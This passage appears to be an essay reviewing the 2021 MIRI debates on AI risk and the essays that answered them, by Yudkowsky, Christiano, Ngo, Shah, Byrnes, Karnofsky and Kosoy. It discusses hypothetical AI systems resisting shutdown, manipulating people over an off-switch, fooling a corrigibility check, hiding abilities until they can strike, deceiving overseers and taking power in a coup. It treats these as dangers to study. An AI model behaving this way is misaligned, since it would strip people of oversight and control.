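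Christiano had a better explanation of why such exchanges go nowhere. Yudkowsky believes in strong regularities that hold across all possible worlds. When someone describes a hopeful world, he picks out a feature that breaks one of these regularities and calls it improbable. The other person sees only one more unlikely detail, since any fully described future is bound to contain many. Telling both people to describe their mainlines doesn't help, because they disagree about the regularity.

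Another reader asked whether Yudkowsky means "pivotal act" literally or as shorthand for the level of intelligence at which an AI's safety really starts to matter. One commenter, going by their understanding of Yudkowsky's views, said that he means it completely literally, and that if something weaker than nanotechnology would be enough, he would want everyone to work on that instead.

Shah's plan was for researchers to find a way of aligning AI that takes few resources compared with making it more capable, for everyone to use it, and for regulation to deal with anyone who didn't. He expected Yudkowsky to reply that this would be a pivotal act, performed by "magical low-cost alignment" that nobody will have before everyone dies. So when he talked to Yudkowsky, he argued about whether such a method was possible rather than about the term "pivotal act". That was sensible, because someone who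 rejects everything Yudkowsky says about melting GPUs still has to answer his doubts about finding such a method.

One reader was "still very vague" about why Yudkowsky thought alignment research itself needed a dangerous AI, if part of the problem is mathematics. In reply, the reader was asked how anyone would state the theorem that an AGI will put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without destroying the world, and was told that whoever could state it would already have done "250% of the work". Yudkowsky hadn't explained so plainly in the first log's discussion of theorem-provers that the trouble begins with knowing what to prove.

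Somebody else asked what the debates had been for, given that everyone involved already took the danger seriously enough to work on it. Shah answered that he wanted to learn other people's underlying models and didn't much care about changing anyone's probability of doom. Coming to believe a new model would probably have mattered more than the rest of a year's work, because it would have changed which research he did. Yudkowsky's model implied that his current research was useless. Shah hadn't expected to adopt a new model, and couldn't easily point to anything he had changed his mind about. But he was confident that he could now state Yudkowsky's view much better than before, so the debate did some good by his standard, even though it moved neither man far.

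A mathematics graduate starting a doctorate in computer science asked Yudkowsky how to make a difference at this late stage. Yudkowsky had no advice, and said it wasn't clear to him what made a difference any more. Other answers on the same page would have encouraged the student, so the theoretical dispute also affected whether the student had reason to enter the field. One respondent thought that most people who could get into a machine-learning doctorate anywhere could do safety work worth funding if they had good mentors, and that mentors were what the field lacked. Another expected alignment to become like other sciences, with room for many people.

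### What the summaries kept and lost

Scott Alexander probably gave the debates their widest audience, through three reviews on his blog. He reviewed Ngo's debate in *Practically-a-book review* (January 2022), focusing on whether an AI can be a tool without being an agent. In *Biological anchors* (February 2022), he discussed Cotra's method of forecasting AGI by comparing computers with living brains and evolution, along with Yudkowsky's criticism of it. He judged the method flawed but thought it might still give a lower bound on how long AGI will take.

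Alexander's readers mostly argued about AI in general, and many could have written their comments without reading the debate. Under the January review on Astral Codex Ten, they asked whether guards could keep an AI locked in a box, whether a machine would resist being switched off, and whether a computer can simulate the laws of physics. One commenter arrived at Yudkowsky's answer to Ngo's planner by saying that anyone who follows an AI's advice has already let it out of the box.

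The takeoff review is the easiest of the three to compare with its sources. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander said he would treat scattered posts and chats "as if it all happened at once". He drew on writing from as far back as 2008 and added illustrations of his own, one of which conveys Yudkowsky's point about smooth trends faster than anything in the logs. In it, an AI's IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a third-tier journal, while the rise from 66 to 200, at the same rate, transforms society.

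Alexander gave the live conversation only a few paragraphs near the end of his summary. He called it "kind of disappointing", because both men were on their best behaviour and spent most of their time looking for where they disagreed. He also replaced arguments he found unclear with his own versions. Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile confused him, because any AI that can keep improving itself is past the critical point in some sense, so he offered a version about how quickly each breakthrough leads to the next. He then judged that version and concluded that Yudkowsky needed a landscape "full of gaps", for which Alexander saw no particular evidence. He introduced self-improvement as the place where he thought Yudkowsky "most wants to take the discussion", which is the kind of inference Yudkowsky had asked people not to make.

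His verdict was "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally". He based it on other people's opinions, which measure who was persuasive rather than who was right. Forecasters on Metaculus gave Christiano's version of a soft takeoff a 69% chance, but that figure had fallen by about 4% after the debate, and the LessWrong survey had also moved towards Yudkowsky.

His review inspired an entrant in a distillation competition at UC Berkeley to do the same for the group log on technology forecasting. The entrant sorted a rambling conversation into three topics (past inventions, start-ups and differences in human ability), and admitted that the division was a little artificial. The start-up part explains the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a *secret*, which the speakers had mostly taken for granted. A secret is something important that people could know but few do. Yudkowsky thought there were probably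 such secrets on the way to AGI, so one group could stumble on one and leave everybody else behind. Christiano thought they existed but became rarer as more people competed to find them.

The distillation includes an observation by Soares, near the end of the log, that Alexander left out. Yudkowsky and Bensinger couldn't apply the gradual view without making bad predictions about Steve Jobs, who had failed to find a successor anywhere near as good as himself, and Christiano and Karnofsky couldn't apply the belief in secrets without making bad predictions about start-ups. Each side was therefore testing a version of the other's theory that the other side wouldn't have recognised.

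One reader found the distillation "much more digestible than the originals", but another got the arithmetic wrong when trying to restate Yudkowsky's case in the comments. The second reader suggested that an AI that makes research 10% better would go from an intelligence of 10 to 11, then 11.1, then 11.11, and level off. The reader conceded after someone pointed out that 10% growth gives 10, 11, 12.1 and 13.31, and never levels off.

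### Whether a chat log was the right form

The series runs to almost 200,000 words. *Two Podcast Opportunities*, a post written soon after MIRI released the logs, puts the material at about 14 hours and suggests that many people who wanted to read it would never find the time. It calls for recordings with a different voice for each speaker. Peter Barnett, who works at MIRI, made such recordings with AI-generated voices in September 2025 as a personal project. Barnett (2025) wrote in *AI generated podcast of the 2021 MIRI Conversations* that, listening again, he found the speakers prescient but couldn't say whether Yudkowsky or Christiano had predicted better, especially about the economy.

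Yudkowsky expected summaries to be a major way for the debate to spread. The length of the logs matters because MIRI published them nearly raw and left other people to decide what the argument was. Shah's emails show how hard that was, even for a specialist who could ask the speakers.

Some readers thought a stricter method would have helped. No77e, in *No77e's Shortform*, called it a waste that the conversations hadn't used structured debate, which might have produced a short, precise account of the disagreements and the reasons for them. Yudkowsky suggested that both sides state their positions first, which would certainly have taken little effort. But a formal debate needs a claim for one side to defend and the other to attack, and Yudkowsky and Christiano spent hours looking for one without success. Rules would have shortened that search but might not have helped them find a claim.

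Another complaint, raised in the question session, was that Yudkowsky responded to a type of person rather than to the person he was talking to. This fits the logs, where he answered Ngo's opening question with a theory about people who think alignment is easy, and began his conversation with Shah with a theory about why people are optimistic. When he told Ngo in the comments that Ngo had been brought up to hold theories to the wrong standard, Ngo asked him to assume "a more interesting error than that". One sympathetic reader concluded that Yudkowsky was basically right but argued his case poorly.

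The habit isn't always a fault, since someone who has heard the same mistake many times may recognise it quickly. But it served Yudkowsky badly with Ngo, who had said at the outset that he was uncertain and had no favourite solution to refute.

The best argument for publishing the raw logs is that they let readers continue the discussion where the speakers had left it. Under the first log, a reader said that Yudkowsky's case against asking an AI for safe plans, which he had struggled all evening to explain, still wasn't getting through. The reader asked why people couldn't train an AI to be aligned the same way they can train it to be competent, by rewarding good answers while they still understand them. Another commenter replied that almost any complicated long-term reward encourages competence, but very few encourage alignment, and one that comes close may still go wrong. Within a few messages,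 the first reader had moved towards Yudkowsky's view, noting that people who gain a lot of power often drift from the values they learned.

The logs also include the false starts, which helps readers who want to know how these researchers reason as well as what they concluded. Bensinger said he preferred partial and personal responses to the series. Such responses suit the material better than a neutral digest would, because readers can write down what did and didn't persuade them without having to decide what Yudkowsky's main idea is.

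The person at LessWrong who chose the first log in the series as a featured post wrote that more dialogues like it between researchers would do good. They also thanked the participants for the inspiration to make such dialogues easier to hold and publish on the site.

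## The essays that answered, up to Christiano's list of June 2022

Some researchers responded in essays rather than comments. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021) shortly after the first log came out, and later told readers of the question session that it was partly a response to that log. In December 2021, Karnofsky answered Yudkowsky's fictional dialogue about forecasting. Christiano's list of agreements and disagreements followed in June 2022, though its connection to the logs is harder to establish.

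### Can a strong planner accept correction?

Yudkowsky had argued in 2017 that an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources by its own standards. His example was a restaurant customer who pays a cent to swap pineapple pizza for mushroom, then another cent to swap back, and so on for ever. Byrnes replied that this is a waste only if the customer cares which pizza arrives. A customer who enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen is paying a little for entertainment. Shah had made the general point in 2018 that any behaviour can be consistent if people can have preferences about a whole course of events, and not only about how things end up.

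Byrnes thought corrigibility was a preference about the course of events. An AI that wants people to *remain* in control can't seize power now and hand it back much later, as one that only wants them to *end up* in control might. In his sketch, the AI rates each plan on how well it fits two ideas, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control", and picks a plan that does well on both. It would reject a plan to disable its own off-switch, which would do badly on the second. Soares had compared human correction to fog that a strong plan must get through, but for Byrnes's AI, leaving people able to interfere is part of what makes a plan good.

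He expected such an AI to be competent, since people have both kinds of preference and still invented rocket engines. But he left open how it would learn the concept of control, and what it would do in strange situations where the concept breaks down. One commenter argued that if something inside the AI has to recognise corrigible plans, the planning part gains the new task of fooling the recogniser. Another said that if the AI prefers to turn off whenever someone presses the switch, it has a reason to manipulate people into pressing or not pressing it. People want the AI to turn off *because* they pressed the switch.

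The objection about fooling the recogniser is serious, and it moves the argument back to training. Byrnes gave a good reason to think that planning well and accepting correction are compatible in principle, but his sketch doesn't include a way to train such a system.

Readers also disagreed about whether Byrnes had understood Yudkowsky. Byrnes had the impression that Yudkowsky expects powerful AIs to care only about future states. One commenter replied that Yudkowsky, too, thinks an AI's preferences will cover whole histories. Byrnes considered the published discussions strong evidence for his own reading, at least of Yudkowsky and Soares.

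### Karnofsky on forecasting from biology

Yudkowsky's dialogue attacked Cotra's report, which uses comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with current methods and when someone could afford it. Alexander gives the report's results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Karnofsky argued that Yudkowsky had wrongly criticised Cotra's report for assuming that current methods would be the ones to produce AGI. Cotra estimated when AGI could arrive by one route that needs a lot of compute. If somebody first finds a route that needs less, AGI will arrive sooner. Karnofsky therefore treated her estimate as a soft upper limit on how long AGI will take.

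That works only if the expensive route leads to AGI. Yudkowsky had doubted it, suspecting that a GPT model scaled up to brain size would stop improving not very far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something fairly similar probably would work, given decades of further innovation. Language models have since gone far beyond GPT-3, which favours Karnofsky. But Yudkowsky was talking about the exact GPT design and training methods of the day, and developers have changed both.

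Yudkowsky also cited Platt's Law, a half-joking rule that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. The report, published in 2020, gave a median of about 2050. Karnofsky replied that "a few decades" had been a good guess for the last few decades. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted human-level machines for 2010 to 2020. His prediction looks impressive compared with the common view that no such machines were coming, and even better if Yudkowsky's short timelines are right.

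A commenter who had tried to reconstruct Yudkowsky's argument thought Karnofsky had missed it. In the commenter's reading, evolution and human researchers search for designs so differently that we can infer little about how much computation one needs from how much the other needs. Karnofsky answered that he needed only an upper limit on the computation required, and that people can surely use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. Another commenter called the argument about evolution Yudkowsky's weakest point and said his strongest was that the report relied too much on enlarging existing models.

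Karnofsky's argument about the ceiling is sound, but it can't settle his disagreement with Yudkowsky, who expected AGI to arrive well below it. Karnofsky accepted this, writing that anyone with other reasons for expecting AGI soon would find nothing in the report to change their mind. He also told a commenter that he often acts as though AGI is ten to fifteen years away, although his median estimate was about forty years, because he thinks work done now would matter most if AGI came that soon.

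### "AGI Ruin"

In June 2022, Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which has more than forty entries. He said he had failed several times to write a well-organised account of why AGI would kill everyone, and had settled for a "poorly organized list of individual rants".

Much of the list condenses what Yudkowsky had argued piecemeal in the logs. It reuses his examples of a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones and of destroying all GPUs. He now states flatly that no pivotal act is weak enough to be safe. He also offers a new comparison, likening corrigibility to getting a system that has learned arithmetic to answer, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. Training might achieve this on familiar problems, but he expects it to fail on new ones.

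He puts most weight on the claim that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", because a failure at a dangerous level of intelligence would leave nobody to try again. He sets a very low bar for success and would accept an AGI that carried out the pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people.

### Christiano's two lists

Christiano's reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), lists 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement. He agrees with Yudkowsky that AI has a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking power from humanity, quite possibly in an abrupt coup. He expects the world to become unrecognisable within years, perhaps months, of AI's first large effects. He also thinks companies will probably be able to sell valuable AI products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures won't force anyone to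 solve it in time. In the comments, he put the risk of losing control of the future to AI at about 20%, compared with the 99.99% he associated with Yudkowsky.

On takeoff, the list repeats Christiano's forecast of steady progress from the September 2021 log, adds that "AI smart enough to improve itself" isn't a crucial threshold, and again rejects the analogy with primate evolution. His new argument is that developers keep training AIs to do impressive things, which selects against the kind of AI Yudkowsky often imagines, one that hides its abilities until it can strike. He concludes that before an AI can build nanotechnology, people will have seen one do something slightly less impressive. He also suggests animal breeding as a better analogy than natural selection. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and corrigibility would probably stay friendly across the current range of human behaviour.

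Christiano sides with Ngo in the first log's dispute over whether AI can help with alignment before it becomes dangerous. He thinks that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it can also greatly speed up alignment research. He says an AI might become superhuman at research before manipulation because developers would train it mainly for research, build its tools for research, and have many copies work on research together.

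Christiano also thinks people could check an AI's proposals, because checking is much easier than inventing in virtually every field. A reader offered a counterexample in Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, which mathematicians generally accepted for eleven years before anyone found the flaw. Kempe wasn't trying to fool anybody, but a misaligned AI might be, so Christiano's experience of ordinary research is weakest as a guide to deliberate deception, which is the case that matters most.

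Christiano suggests several ways that aligned AI could lower the danger without a single decisive "pivotal act". One is to demonstrate the risk convincingly, which Ngo also suggested in the first log. Another is for aligned AIs to use up the opportunities, or "free energy", that a rogue AI might have exploited to grow explosively. A commenter doubted that aligned AIs would do this, because cautious people won't let an AI they half trust break into a rival's nuclear weapons systems, whereas a rogue AI doesn't need permission.

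Christiano's political objection goes further than Ngo's. He argues that a laboratory with enough power to restrict computers everywhere could also impose a new world order, and that governments would see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks ordinary efforts to change policy are unlikely to succeed, but that their odds are better than those Yudkowsky gives for humanity's survival.

On trial and error, Christiano is answering "AGI Ruin" more than the logs. He accuses Yudkowsky of confusing the claim that people must succeed on the first critical try, which he accepts, with the claim that they can't learn anything from experiments beforehand, which he doesn't. The charge is partly unfair, because "AGI Ruin" allows that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems. Yudkowsky doubts how much of it will still apply later. If the problems of superintelligence appear one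 after another as AI improves, and deception comes around the middle, about half of the problems will first appear after AIs have begun to deceive people.

Christiano replies that this hardly changes the odds of survival, because people who fail to solve deception die anyway and people who solve it can go on to study the other problems. That is a good answer for problems that eventually appear in a system people can survive, but it doesn't help with any that arise only once an AI could defeat humanity.

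Christiano uses the word "overconfident" throughout the list. He recalls that Yudkowsky wrongly predicted that physicists were mistaken about the Higgs boson, and had expected AGI to come from a small group instead of a large industry. Christiano asks for predictions, as he did in the comments on the first takeoff log, but now he offers an alternative. Yudkowsky could set out his arguments in full and answer objections to them, just as two mathematicians whose intuitions disagree about a new theorem, even after training on other proofs, should settle the matter with a proof. This is fairer than asking only for forecasts, because a true theory might make few distinctive predictions before the end.

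### How much the list owes to the conversations

Christiano says "AGI Ruin" partly prompted his list, and he answers several of that post's points by number. He doesn't acknowledge the conversations as a prompt, but the list has traces of them. On sudden gains in capability he writes, "We've talked about this before", and he says he "remain[s] happy to make predictions", which fits the offers he had made to Yudkowsky in the chat and the comments.

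The rest is inference from shared authors and subjects, and Christiano might have written much the same list without the conversations. He had held his view of takeoff since at least 2018, so he didn't get it from the logs, and "AGI Ruin" alone gave him enough to disagree with on pivotal acts and alignment research.

The link is clearer in the comments under the list. Ngo wrote that Yudkowsky had told him many times in their debate how hard these ideas were to explain. He thought someone who understood them well enough to be so confident would have found them easier to explain. A reader objected that an expert's intuitions can be ahead of the expert's ability to explain them. Ngo agreed that this happens, but said it was why he had pressed for predictions in the debate. He said Yudkowsky had seemed confused about why he cared about predictions, which made him trust Yudkowsky's intuitions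 less. Another reader thought much of the list depended on whether AI can help with alignment before it becomes dangerous. Shah had distilled part of that argument, and this reader wanted somebody to distill the rest of the conversations.

### How readers received it

Shah went through the list point by point and agreed with almost all of it. But he thought it was a high bar for AI to make human work on alignment obsolete before it understood the world better than people do, and Christiano withdrew that clause. The two also read one passage of "AGI Ruin" differently. Christiano had taken Yudkowsky to be dismissing AIs that train on millions of small, safe tasks. Shah thought Yudkowsky meant that such an AI would either be too weak to build nanotechnology or have learned a general intelligence that kills people when they ask it to build nanotechnology.

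Another reader had privately written a list of disagreements with "AGI Ruin" before seeing Christiano's, and found about a dozen points in common. This overlap is better evidence of a widely shared view than agreement after reading Christiano's list would be. Yudkowsky asked, "Why privately?!" He was told that his scorn for other people's ideas taught them to keep quiet, although one commenter thought most people stay silent for more ordinary reasons, such as feeling they are still learning.

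A less senior reader who worked through all 27 disagreements moved towards Christiano on several. The argument about research and manipulation was new to this reader, who admitted they had leaned towards Yudkowsky partly because they had read more of his writing than anyone else's. A later reviewer of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* judged that most people working on alignment had been, and still were, closer to Christiano where the two differ. MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, linked to the list in its strategy curriculum in March 2024.

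Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of alignment, was more critical. In December 2023 she reviewed the list for LessWrong's 2022 Review, in which users reassess that year's posts. She traced many of the disagreements to takeoff speed and described how progress could be smooth and still surprise everyone. Christiano had modelled growth with the equation *dx/dt = x²*, in which ability *x* rises continuously and becomes infinite at a finite date. Kosoy imagined AI designed specifically for self-improvement following a separate, steeper curve that starts below this one and then overtakes it.

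If the curves follow *dx/dt = ax²* with different values of *a*, the time left before the explosion is *1/(ax)*. If *a* is ten times larger on the new curve, ability doesn't jump when the curves cross, but growth becomes ten times faster and a remaining ten years shrink to one. Smooth progress beforehand therefore doesn't guarantee a long warning. This calculation doesn't show that a steeper curve exists, and Kosoy relied on her own theoretical models for that.

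She agreed that Yudkowsky was often overconfident, but thought Christiano had left out an important reason for worry. Something that engineers overlook in a rocket's design is much more likely to make the rocket explode than to save fuel. She argued that uncertainty about AI should make people more afraid for the same reason, and she wanted them to stop advancing its capabilities and think first. The comparison is persuasive if a good future is as narrow a target as a successful launch. Christiano thinks alignment could succeed in many separate ways, so he would have grounds to reject it.

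Kosoy had called Yudkowsky's camp "Poets", people who hope to solve problems on paper before they appear in real systems. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't expect paper solutions to work either, and wanted humanity to "back off and augment intelligence". Asked how the augmented people would solve alignment, he said that any group still needing his hints should wait and augment further. One reader found this answer coy. Another commenter expected progress to be gradual up to AGI, as Christiano did, but then to jump to superintelligence within months, because AIs that can do research by themselves will do it much faster than people.

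Yudkowsky returned to the chat format with Scott Alexander in a follow-up to the series, released in January 2023. Alexander asked why AIs wouldn't learn morality as children do. When parents punish children for stealing, he said, a few learn only to avoid getting caught, but most come to dislike stealing itself. Yudkowsky answered that this depends on particular machinery in the human brain, which an AI trained by other means won't share. He added that so many things go wrong at once that getting a few right wouldn't be enough.
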